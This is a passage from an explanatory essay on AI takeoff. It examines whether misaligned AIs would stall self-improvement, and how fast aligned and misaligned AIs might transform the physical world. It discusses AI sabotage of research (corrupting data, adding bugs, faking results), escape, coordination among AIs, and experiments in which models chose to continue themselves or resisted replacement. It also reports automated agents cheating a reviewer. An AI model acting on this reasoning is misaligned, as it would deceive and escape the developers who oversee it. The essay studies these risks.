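In his example, a company rewards an AI for making paperclips. The AI earns its rewards by bending metal, so it learns to value bending for its own sake. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an AI learns a goal that went along with the reward during training but isn't the same thing. Salib cites a real experiment in which an AI was rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key. Training always included more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key. It still did this when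 there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

Suppose the bending AI now trains a successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster than bending them, and it learns to value casting. The company would consider this an improvement, but the bending AI would have created a more capable rival that would use the world's metal for casting instead of bending. The bending AI would have reason to stop the successor, and the successor, expecting this, would have reason to disable the bending AI first.

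A misaligned AI could avoid the problem by giving the successor its actual goal instead of the company's reward. But it would first have to find that goal among its billions of parameters, and people don't know how to do that either. Salib concludes that aligning a more capable AI is roughly as hard for an AI as it is for humans.

An AI would hesitate to build a more capable successor only if it could see the danger. Salib thinks it would see the danger, because doing so is easier than building the successor. The AI needs only to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Building the successor requires that understanding as well as expertise at the frontier of machine learning. Aligning the successor should be hardest, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with the right goals. If AIs gain easier abilities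 before harder ones, they will see the risk first, then learn to build successors, and later learn to align them.

Salib also considers the other possible orders. An AI that learned to align successors first would improve itself without stopping. Salib argues that we should be glad to find this likely, even though it sounds dangerous, because it would mean that aligning AI is easier than improving it, and humans can already improve it. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau at roughly human-level AI, "at least if the AIs have any say".

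The idea is older than Salib's paper. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers listed lack of motivation among the things that could stop an intelligence explosion, the process in which AIs keep building better AIs. The economist Joshua Gans later modelled an AI's incentives to improve itself. As Salib points out, Gans assumed that an AI could do this only by creating narrower systems that specialise in gaining power, and that it couldn't solve alignment. The boldest claim is in a 2023 forum post, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, which calls a fast misaligned takeoff "impossible" unless somebody builds a misaligned AI that can solve alignment.

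### How long would the stall last?

Salib's AI doesn't refuse to improve forever. It waits until it can give a successor its own goals. Let *C* be the months of capability research between the first AI that can build its own successor and superintelligence, and let *L* be the months the AI needs to learn how to pass on its goals. If it works on both problems at once, the gap is

max(*C*, *L*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *C* is 18 months. If *L* is 12 months, the AI solves alignment before it needs the solution, so there is no delay. If *L* is 36 months, the gap doubles to 36 months. The stall therefore happens only if alignment takes the AI longer than capability research. Salib has a reason to expect this, since the stalled AI would have to do its alignment research without help from anything smarter than itself.

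Among the AI Futures Project's milestones, the stall would begin around the superhuman AI researcher and lengthen the gap between that milestone and superintelligence. The gap between the Automated Coder and the superhuman AI researcher would hardly change, because people still choose the research at that stage. Salib considers the stall good for humans, who could use the extra time to solve alignment before the AIs do.

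### Refusing may not stop the successor

Developers may order an AI to build its successor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that frontier models already contribute to the development of their successors, and they do so because the company asks them to. A misaligned AI in that position has to consider the consequences of refusing.

A simple model makes the choice clearer. Suppose the AI values a future with a successor that shares its goals at 1 and a future with a successor that doesn't at 0. A future with no successor is worth *v*, somewhere in between. If the AI helps, the successor shares its goals with probability *p*. If the AI refuses or secretly sabotages the work, there is a probability *r* that nobody builds a successor. Otherwise someone else builds one with different goals. The AI should help when

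*p* > *r* × *v*.

With invented numbers, the answer depends heavily on how much power the AI has:

| Position of the misaligned AI | *v* | *r* | Helps if the chance of passing on its goals is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder under close supervision | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Manager of most of a company's research | 0.3 | 0.6 | 18% |
| AI that already controls the world | 0.9 | 0.95 | about 86% |

A misaligned AI that writes code under human supervision has little to lose by building a more capable successor. It can't do much for its goals while people are watching, and they would replace it if it stopped being useful, so even a small chance of creating a powerful ally is worth taking. An AI that already controls the world has more reason to hesitate, because it can wait, and it could lose everything if the successor turned out not to be an ally.

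This is a problem for Salib's prediction, because AIs at about human level are the easiest for people to overrule. He suggests that such AIs could secretly hold humans back by corrupting data, adding bugs to code, damaging hardware or faking results that lead researchers to dead ends. He adds that they would have an extra motive, since companies tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. But the sabotage would have to stop progress, escape notice and happen at every leading company.

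An AI that couldn't align its successor might try to escape instead of stalling. In the AXRP interview, Lifland considers this perhaps the strongest case for escaping, because the AI expects to lose if it stays. He doubts escape would work well, since the leading companies control most of the chips and an escaped AI probably couldn't get enough computing power to keep up with their AIs. The company would then build the successor, and the AI's fear of it would not have lengthened the gap.

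### Competition between AIs

Even an AI that is free to refuse to build a successor may expect another AI to build one, and one is enough to end the delay. If ten AIs decide independently and each has a 95 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is about 60 per cent. With fifty AIs, it falls to about 8 per cent.

Salib expects AIs to coordinate better than this. Only a few would be able to improve themselves at first, exact copies could predict one another's decisions, and AIs might show each other their code to prove what they intend. He also suggests that the situation may be a *stag hunt*, where each player prefers to hold back as long as the others do, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by breaking the agreement whatever the others do. The AIs would still have to trust one another to hold back.

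Salib's argument is strongest if every leading AI is a copy of the same model. AIs from different companies would find it harder to coordinate. Salib admits that sharing code helps only if the other side can understand the relevant parts, which may be a difficult interpretability problem. An AI that could reliably read a rival's goals from its parameters would also have solved much of the problem that kept it from building a successor. AIs might instead verify an agreement indirectly, for example by monitoring who is using large amounts of computing power. That would let them coordinate without solving alignment, but they would need access to data centres that people presumably still control.

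### More copies and faster chips

An AI could get more done without creating anything with new goals by running more copies of itself or moving to faster hardware. This seems much safer than training a new model.

Salib has several answers. Training usually rewards an AI only for what it does itself, so it may learn a goal that refers to itself, such as maximising the amount of metal it bends. A copy would then want to maximise the amount that the copy bends, and the two would compete. Large groups, such as corporations and governments, also behave in ways that none of their members intended. Better hardware might require a chip factory, which people would probably notice. Even running faster could change an AI's priorities, because a mind thousands of times faster than the world around it would find different plans attractive.

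There is some evidence that groups behave differently from individuals. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents do. That supports Salib's general point, but a misaligned AI would care about whether a team of its copies would serve its own goals.

Copies would probably not be enough to reach the last milestone, superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project defines by how far an AI surpasses the best humans. A million average researchers might never match the insight of one exceptional researcher. But copies could do alignment research. If ten times as many copies cut *L* from 36 months to 15, the stall in the earlier example would disappear, because capability research would still take 18 months. An AI that trusts its copies may therefore stall only briefly before it is ready to build something smarter.

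### Are an AI's own goals easier to pass on?

Aligning AI is hard for people partly because human values are complicated, and an AI may want something simpler. In *truepath's shortform*, truepath asked how AIs could improve themselves if alignment is so hard. Someone replied that "alignment" usually means alignment with humanity, so a paperclip-making AI only has to solve "alignment-with-paperclipping".

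Salib's bending AI shows why this may not help much. "Make paperclips" is easy to write down, but training may give the AI a messier goal that it can't describe. A short description of the goal is useful only if the AI knows the description is right and can make another system adopt that goal.

Lifland gives other reasons an AI might succeed where humans fail. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 slows capability research to gain time for aligning its successor, so the scenario treats the problem as hard. But he estimates that Agent-4 puts at least a thousand times as much thought into the problem as human researchers would, after adjusting for quality. Reproducing a goal that training has already produced once may also be easier than creating a different one. An AI that changes itself gradually could check after each step that its goals are unchanged, although the interviewer, Daniel Filan, noted that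 companies usually train a larger model from scratch.

Agent-4 can also build a successor without knowing its own goals. As Filan describes it, Agent-4 gives its successor the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, so Agent-4 doesn't have to write down everything it wants and can work that out later. The successor would still have to be reliably loyal to a less capable system, which is very close to what humans want from AI and don't know how to guarantee.

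Experiments on *subliminal learning* suggest that models can pass on traits without trying to. For example, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes becomes fond of cats too, although the numbers have no apparent connection to cats. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when both models come from the same original model.

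An AI that trained its successor on its own output might therefore pass on some of its character automatically. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, a successor that a company trains in full might not inherit anything this way. Passing on a fondness for cats also doesn't show that an AI could pass on a complete set of goals.

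Evidence that goals drift from one generation to the next is also indirect. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey of the risks of AIs repeatedly improving themselves, uses the term "intent drift" for updates that shift an agent's priorities away from its intended goals. It cites experiments in which narrow training changed a model's broader behaviour, but says these don't by themselves establish drift across updates. So *L* could be years, as Salib's argument suggests, or close to zero.

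In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares write, "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will", because greater intelligence helps with whatever one wants. They argue that today's AIs understand their own parameters no better than people understand their own neurons. They expect this to change, perhaps because AIs will learn to edit their parameters or will design a new kind of AI that is easier to understand.

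This is compatible with a stall because Salib is concerned with the time before AIs can edit themselves reliably, while Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly concerned with the time after. They mainly argue that an AI would repair only what it considers a flaw, and an AI that doesn't care about people would have no reason to consider its indifference a flaw. It might also remove a trait that people like, for instance by replacing something like curiosity with a more efficient calculation of the value of information. An AI that welcomes some changes to its goals would have less to fear from a successor than Salib's bending AI, which wants its goal to stay exactly the same.

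### An AI may not see the danger

Salib's order of abilities could fail if the systems that improve AI don't have goals of their own. He acknowledges that humans might build narrow tools that are excellent at machine learning research but have no awareness of themselves. Such a tool would not fear its successor. Salib calls this a serious danger but doesn't count it as *self*-improvement, because the tool isn't pursuing a goal of its own. Anyone forecasting milestones still has to count it, because the dates depend on when a more capable AI exists, regardless of why it was built.

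An AI could also understand the risk but underestimate it. Salib notes that GPT-4 could already explain why a more capable AI might threaten a less capable one. But many people who can explain the argument build more capable AI anyway, some because they think their safety methods are good enough. Companies that reward AIs for research results may make them similarly optimistic.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how such a mistake could happen without any sabotage. Alignment research includes vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so AIs doing this research may produce a convincing case that a successor is safe, with errors that neither they nor humans notice. The paper is about AIs working for people, but an AI that wanted to pass on its own goals could make the same errors. It would then build a successor without pausing, and the successor would have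 goals that neither it nor its developers wanted. Takeoff would be as fast as if the AI had solved alignment, but *A*₁ and *A*₂ could describe two different kinds of misalignment.

### What models choose for their successors

No current AI has had to decide whether to build a superintelligence, but researchers have given models hypothetical versions of the choice. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained separate versions of each of five open models to use "I" for their parameters, the process currently running, their model family, their goal or their preferences. The training text explained what each kind of self was and when it would end, but contained no wishes or intentions.

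Hao and Ho then told each model that it had developed a much more capable successor and would soon retire. The model could make the successor its own continuation, make it put the old model's instructions above the operator's, or make it follow the operator. The averages across the five models were as follows:

| What the model calls "I" | Continuation of itself | Obeys the old model first | Follows the operator |
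|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its parameters | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| The running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

The models without special training almost always let the operator decide what the successor would be like. Versions that identified with something a successor could inherit often tried to continue themselves instead. Hao and Ho also removed the option of leaving the decision to the operator, and asked whether a successor should keep the model's current preferences or get different ones. Even the models without special training then chose to keep their current preferences 98 per cent of the time.

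In another scenario, closer to Salib's argument, a maintainer proposes to shut the model down and give its work to a replacement. Versions that identified with their preferences approved the proposal 84 per cent of the time if the replacement was identical to them, but only 13 per cent if it was unrelated. For versions that identified with their goal, the figures were 95 and 52 per cent. The untrained models were slightly more willing to give way to the unrelated system. A model's willingness to accept a successor can depend on whether the successor preserves what the model identifies with, as Salib would predict, but in this experiment it did so only after special training.

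None of these models could act on its answers, and Hao and Ho caution that models may not do what they say they would. The successor scenarios also leave out the option of not building a successor, which is the one Salib cares about. A test question in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) leaves it out too, asking a model to choose between a successor with the developers' goals and one that is loyal to the model while appearing aligned to evaluators. Such questions can test whether a model would pass on its values, but not whether it would decline to build a successor if it thought it might fail to pass them on.

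### AI researchers that align other AIs

If current AIs are already good at aligning models, *L* may be short and Salib's stall may never happen. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well current AIs do on alignment problems that are easy to measure.

The study covers ten alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests) and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, with about half an hour of training per attempt. They shared results and built on one another's code.

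A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks. The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline).

If a model scores 0.6 before training and 0.8 after, for example, the method has closed half the gap. The program combined the benchmark results using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any of them fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others. It also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

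For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's score on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans closed 20 per cent.

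Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The humans submitted an idea and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases. Usually they resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, but in a few cases they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer.

A smaller experiment in the same study is more relevant to successors. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 has 156 points and Opus 4.8 has 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best one had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to an alignment score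 of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

So an AI can improve the measured behaviour of a slightly more capable model quickly and with little data. This is some evidence against Salib's view that the ability to align a more capable AI will probably arrive last. But a two-point lead is tiny compared with the distance from human-level AI to superintelligence. People also chose the ten failures and decided how to measure them. A misaligned AI that wanted to pass on its own goals would have to write a test for those goals, which requires knowing what they are.

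Some failures have no benchmark because they are rare or because weaker models never showed them, and these might matter most in a superintelligence. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might then use to make the successor more capable. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title describes the result better because it limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

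Chen and colleagues also give a reason to expect *L* to grow. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each attempt took half an hour. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each attempt to fix them would take far longer. Capability research gets quicker feedback, so alignment could fall behind. A stall would then become more likely later in takeoff, when the remaining alignment problems are the ones where each attempted fix takes a long time.

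### Would an aligned AI hesitate too?

Salib's argument doesn't require the first AI's goals to be bad, because an aligned AI also needs a successor that shares its goals. If an AI that aimed at human flourishing built a superintelligence with other goals, people would suffer. If aligned and misaligned AIs both needed 36 months to learn how to align a successor, both takeoffs would stall for the same length of time, and observers couldn't use the delay to tell which kind of AI was involved.

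An aligned AI could work openly with human researchers and use as much computing power as the company would give it. A misaligned AI would have to disguise its project as the alignment work people had asked for, and those people might notice that the successor was learning the wrong goals. This should make *L* longer for the misaligned AI. But the aligned AI might lose part of this advantage because it would have to convince people that its successor is safe, a step the misaligned AI would skip if nobody was checking.

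Aligned and misaligned AIs could both build more capable successors in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AIs about as capable as humans could first build a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust, using the same methods that had worked on the AIs themselves. Each step would pose much the same problem that humans had just solved. But small errors can add up. If, for illustration, each generation had a 98 per cent chance of keeping the right goals, the chance of keeping them through ten generations would be 82 per cent.

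The two AIs also differ in how much they have to lose, which is *v* in the condition *p* > *r* × *v*. The supervised misaligned coder gets almost nothing from a world without a successor, so it should help build one even if the successor has only a 2 per cent chance of sharing its goals. An aligned coder at the same company would think a world without a successor fairly good, since people are still in charge and can build one later. If *v* is 0.6 for the aligned coder, and voicing its doubts has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project, it should help only if the successor has more than a 30 per cent chance of sharing its goals. It would therefore urge caution in many cases where the misaligned coder would keep quiet and carry on.

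People might not listen to an aligned AI's doubts about building a successor. If the AI is corrigible, it would then build the successor as instructed, and its doubts would not change when the successor is built. If people did listen, takeoff would be slower with an aligned AI than with a misaligned one, which is the opposite of what Salib's argument seems to imply. The misaligned AI has the stronger reason to wait only once it has enough power to be comfortable without a successor and to stop anyone else from building one.

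## Does alignment change how fast AI transforms the physical world?

A superintelligence would have to start with the mines, power plants and robots that already existed, whatever its goals. It might design better ones in days, but people or machines would still have to dig up copper and pour concrete. Several later milestones depend on this physical work: AI that can survive and grow without people, the automation of nearly the whole economy, a thousandfold rise in energy output, and the settlement of space.

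Rapid industrial growth might not need superintelligence. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, even if AI can do only the cognitive work humans do and nobody invents any other new technology.

### Machines that build machines

If companies built twice as many factories today, they would struggle to find workers for them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would remove the worker shortage, because factories can make more robots. A $30,000 robot that does the work of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, which is about six weeks if it runs around the clock.

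To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Making steel takes machine tools, for example, and making machine tools takes steel. Binder then uses John von Neumann's method to find the mix of industries that lets them all grow together as fast as possible. That growth rate depends on how the economy uses its output and how it makes things. The fastest rate below is Binder's central estimate in *The AI industrial explosion part 3*.

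| How the automated economy runs | Time to double its output |
|---|---|
| Current production methods, as much reinvestment as possible | About 1 year |
| Same methods, but only half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Same methods, but without fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Methods chosen for speed, such as cheap, short-lived equipment | 4 to 8 months |

Growth would be slower at first, because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce today. Binder estimates that if human-level AI arrived now, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

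These are calculations of what is physically possible once robots can do nearly all physical work, so they don't show when that will happen. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, doubts it will be soon. In Cotra and Lee's debate, he describes small delivery robots that six years earlier seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots are still far from everywhere, perhaps because they need too much repair and human help to be very profitable.

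### Limits on any builder

Energy limits how fast any economy can grow. If a power system takes τ years to produce the energy needed to build it, an economy that runs on such systems can't grow faster than 1/τ per year, so it can't double in less than about 0.69τ years. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* puts τ at about 1.6 years for today's solar power in an economy without fossil fuels, so output would take at least about 1.1 years to double.

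Much of the material in a modern solar panel is there to keep it working outdoors for decades. A fast-growing economy could use flimsier panels that last only a year. Binder describes a system of such panels, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, that generates as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Counting the factories that build it and supply-chain delays, he estimates that the system could double in about 16 days.

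That figure applies only to energy, and the design uses a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Robots and chips have longer supply chains, which might take longer to double. One commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* had expected advanced chips to be the main bottleneck, though probably not one severe enough to prevent rapid growth.

Materials become a limit later. Covering all of the world's land with Binder's panels would take about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, three and a half times known resources. These limits apply to both the flourishing system and the paperclip system, so any difference in their speed would have to come from which actions each would take and how people respond.

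### Growing without people

Self-sufficient AI requires robots and factories as well as ability. Cotra points out that AIs might be able to run their whole supply chain but still need people, because people had kept control of building and maintaining power plants. She doubts this would last more than a couple of years, since AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate. She thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

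Lee's doubts are partly about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies would train AIs on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

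Lee thinks AI could run a whole society a decade or more before robots replace human bodies, if willing workers wore cameras and earpieces and did what the AI told them. He guesses this would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they wouldn't accept it. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill also expect a stage in which AI directs human labour, followed by one in which machines reproduce without human help.

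Alignment matters most at this stage, because people can refuse to cooperate. An aligned AI could ask for their help openly, while a misaligned AI could get the same help for as long as it hid its goals. If people found out, it would have to coerce them or do without their help. If Lee is right about the timing, it might have to hide its goals for a decade.

A misaligned AI that wants everyone dead has to become self-sufficient first, or it would die with them. An aligned AI has no such need, and people might prefer that it never became self-sufficient. They could keep a few essential jobs for themselves as a safeguard, which would hardly slow growth at first. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. By the same reasoning, a thousandfold increase with the same workforce would leave people at most one task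 in a thousand. People would eventually have to choose between this safeguard and more growth.

The milestone of automating nearly the whole economy may also depend on what people choose. They may want humans to keep babysitting and singing even when machines could do it, and Binder notes that this wouldn't stop factories from multiplying. An aligned takeoff could therefore automate almost all physical production but leave many services to people. If the milestone counts those services, an aligned society might never reach it.

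### What would slow each kind of AI?

An aligned AI would probably need permission to build. Landowners could refuse to sell, voters could protect a forest, and governments could demand safety tests. It would also use part of its output for homes, medicine and other things people wanted. With current methods, avoiding fossil fuels to protect the climate would make its doubling time nearly twice as long, though better solar power could reverse much of that increase.

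A misaligned AI in control of its own industry could ignore all of this. Authoritarian countries offer a partial comparison. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that they might grow faster than democracies because they can reinvest more of their output and may be more willing to ignore environmental rules. A misaligned AI that had no people to provide for could go further in both respects.

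But a misaligned AI would first need to gain control. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) repeats an argument from the writer J. Storrs Hall that an AI trying to become a superpower alone would have to outpace the world economy, and would do better to specialise, sell its services and buy what it needed. A misaligned AI that did this would have to serve customers and obey most laws, so its industry might grow no faster than an aligned AI's for several doublings.

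Attacking people early could badly set back an AI. Binder expects that factories might have more human workers during the first years of the boom, because robots would still be scarce. An AI that killed or alienated those workers would lose their labor when it most needed it.

New technology might let a misaligned AI avoid this problem. Cotra suggests that superintelligent AI could direct laboratory work to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves and replace much of the human supply chain. Lee thinks this technology might take decades to develop. Binder doubts that anything like algae could power a real economy because, although algae can double in a couple of hours, they can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. He doesn't rule out more advanced nanotechnology.

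### Example: growing a thousandfold

Doubling ten times multiplies output by 1,024, so a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. If each doubling takes *d* years and the builder waits *w* years before starting, the total is

*w* + 10*d*.

At one doubling a year, an AI that starts immediately needs ten years. If people take five years to decide what they want before the AI starts building, it needs fifteen. The doubling times below are Binder's, but the delays and the damage are invented:

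| Builder | Delay before growth | Doubling time | Time to a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, starts immediately | None | 1 year | 10 years |
| Aligned, waits for people to decide | 5 years | 1 year | 15 years |
| Aligned, spends half its output on people | None | 20 months | About 17 years |
| Misaligned, fights a war that destroys three-quarters of industry | 2 years of war, then 2 years of rebuilding | 1 year | 14 years |
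| Misaligned, takes control without a fight and builds for speed | None | 8 months | About 7 years |

Spending half of output on people delays the milestone more than deliberating for five years does, because the spending slows every doubling. The war delays the misaligned AI only briefly, because an economy that doubles every year can replace three-quarters of its industry in two years. This assumes the surviving industry can still make everything it needs. If the war destroyed the only factories that make some vital part, growth might stop completely.

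An aligned AI transforms the physical world faster than a misaligned one in some of these cases and more slowly in others. It has the best chance of being faster if people trust it and want rapid growth, and a misaligned AI would have to fight for control. It would probably be slower if people wanted to proceed carefully and a misaligned AI would have taken over quietly.

Waiting is also riskier with a rival. If two builders start at the same size and one waits five years while the other doubles every year, the other ends up 32 times as large. An aligned AI can therefore safely deliberate for long only if no rival is expanding in the meantime, or if it can stop any that are.

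### A thousandfold rise in energy

People use about 18 terawatts of power. Binder's figures imply that covering all the world's land with his panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times as much. A thousandfold increase would need three times the land area, so the panels would have to cover much of the ocean too. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the ceiling for solar power on Earth higher, at about 3,000 times current use. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts current use at about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so reaching that ceiling would take about 30 per cent of that sunlight.

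Nuclear fusion would need much less land, but it would heat the planet. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and fusion adds heat that sunlight would not have brought. A thousandfold increase from fusion alone would equal about a tenth of incoming sunlight. Since Earth reflects about 30 per cent of sunlight, the extra heat would be about 14 per cent of what the planet now absorbs (0.10 ÷ 0.70). The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the temperature at which Earth radiates to space, now about 255 kelvin, would have to rise to

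255 × 1.14^(1/4) ≈ 264 kelvin.

This is a warming of about 9°C without any greenhouse gases. (Solar panels add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway.)

People would be unlikely to accept that much warming, or panels over all the land and much of the sea. An aligned AI would therefore probably decline to raise energy use on Earth's surface a thousandfold, even though it could. A misaligned AI might not care about crops or coastlines, and its machines could probably tolerate more heat than people can.

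The aligned AI could still pass the milestone if energy use in space counts. Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power collected in space could supply about a billion times as much energy as Earth-based solar. Factories and computers that used it there would radiate their heat away from Earth, so energy use could grow a thousandfold without people losing their habitats. An aligned AI, unlike a misaligned one, may therefore need to expand into space before it can reach the energy milestone.

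### Settling space

One possible milestone is the first settlement beyond Earth that can build copies of itself from local materials. A misaligned AI with far-reaching goals would have a reason to build such a settlement because of instrumental convergence.

Many human values also favour expansion. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that every year of delay in settling space wastes energy and matter that could support enormous numbers of worthwhile lives. But he thought utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed. Because galaxies last for billions of years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. An aligned AI with these values would settle space eventually, but it might not do so quickly.

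Waiting a few years makes even less difference once expansion reaches other stars. On Davidson and colleagues' figures, industry inside the solar system could double about 41 times from today before it used all the sun's energy. Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits expansion, so the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time. After a thousand years of expansion at a steady speed, a civilisation that had started five years late would have reached only about 1.5 per cent less space.

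People might still choose never to settle other planets, because they want to leave them untouched or fear that distant settlements would become rivals they couldn't control. They could also disagree about who should own other planets, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends designing rules for such claims before the race begins. While people decided, an aligned AI could build hospitals and housing, and wait for permission only before taking steps that are hard to undo, such as launching self-replicating probes.

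Some misaligned AIs would have no reason to send probes to other stars either. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42 years to reach the nearest star, so an AI that cared only about the next ten years would gain nothing from sending one. It could still benefit from factories that double every year. An AI that cared only about the next week might not even build the factories.

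### Could anyone stop growing?

An aligned AI would have strong reasons to pursue the first few doublings of physical output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, or at least three or four doublings. After that, the reasons to keep growing depend more on what people want. Some might want custom-built mansions or vastly more computing power, while others might be content to stop.

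Competition could push countries to keep growing past the point where they would prefer to stop. Industrial capacity supports military power, so a country that stopped growing would soon be at the mercy of one that didn't. Binder thinks that even if the United States and China agreed not to build robots, they would have to prevent every other country from building them. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* likewise describes choosing low growth as unstable under competition. Even if each rival country had an AI that faithfully served it, the countries could still cover more of the planet in factories than any of their citizens wanted.

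A decision to stop would therefore have to hold worldwide. Settling space would be especially hard to prevent, since a single group could reach that milestone by launching a probe.

Both aligned and misaligned AI would probably automate most physical production, because automation helps with nearly any large project. Both would probably also build machines that could keep running without people, although a society with aligned AI might choose to keep its AIs dependent on people. Misaligned AI with long-term, wide-ranging goals is more likely than aligned AI to cross the remaining thresholds, such as a thousandfold rise in energy use on Earth or the settlement of other stars. Aligned AI might forgo these if people decided against them and could enforce that decision.

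## Does the length of the gaps affect whether the AI ends up aligned?

The length of the gap between two milestones can affect whether the later system is aligned. If two years pass between the Automated Coder and TED-AI, people have two years to study the first system and fix the problems they find before anyone completes the second. If three months pass, they may have to rely on methods that nobody has tried on anything so capable. Alignment can also lengthen or shorten the gap, so *A*₁ helps determine *T*₂ − *T*₁, which in turn helps determine *A*₂.

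A longer gap isn't always safer, though. Rivals can catch up while a company waits, and the supply of chips can grow, making the next stage faster. Even without those problems, waiting helps only if someone learns something useful in the meantime.

### What people could do with the time

Sarma noted in 2017 that a slow takeoff may give people a chance to intervene if the first systems have serious design flaws. But if the systems are correctly designed, Sarma argued, a hard takeoff would be less disruptive because it would shorten the period in which less capable systems make clumsy changes to the world.

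Both claims can be true. Extra time is most useful when the AI is misaligned, but the people who choose the speed usually don't know whether it is. A slow takeoff is therefore a precaution. If the AI turns out to be aligned, people will have waited longer for its benefits and gained little. Sarma's argument also covers only disruption caused by an AI's lack of skill. People might struggle to adjust to very sudden changes even if an AI made them skilfully.

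An extra month late in takeoff may be worth more than an extra month early on. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for American regulation, gives two reasons. Hurrying is more dangerous when AIs are more capable, and more capable AIs can do more of the safety research. One of the proposals would make companies use at least 70 per cent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. The group sees it as a drawback that most of the extra time this created would come while AIs were still relatively weak.

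Ideally, the group would have outside assessors estimate how much risk each company is running, and have the government cap that risk. A company could then move quickly when it had good evidence of safety. If a company caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, the cap would push the company to withdraw the model, which is more useful than slowing the project and continuing to run the model. The group admits that this would depend on honest and competent assessors, and that companies would pressure them.

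### Could a few months be enough?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has argued that a short gap could be enough to make later AIs safe if the AIs at its start are aligned. He imagines AIs that outperform top human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy, and that try hard even on work that people can't easily check. In this scenario, their company spends 20 per cent of its resources on making future models safe and 80 per cent on making them more capable.

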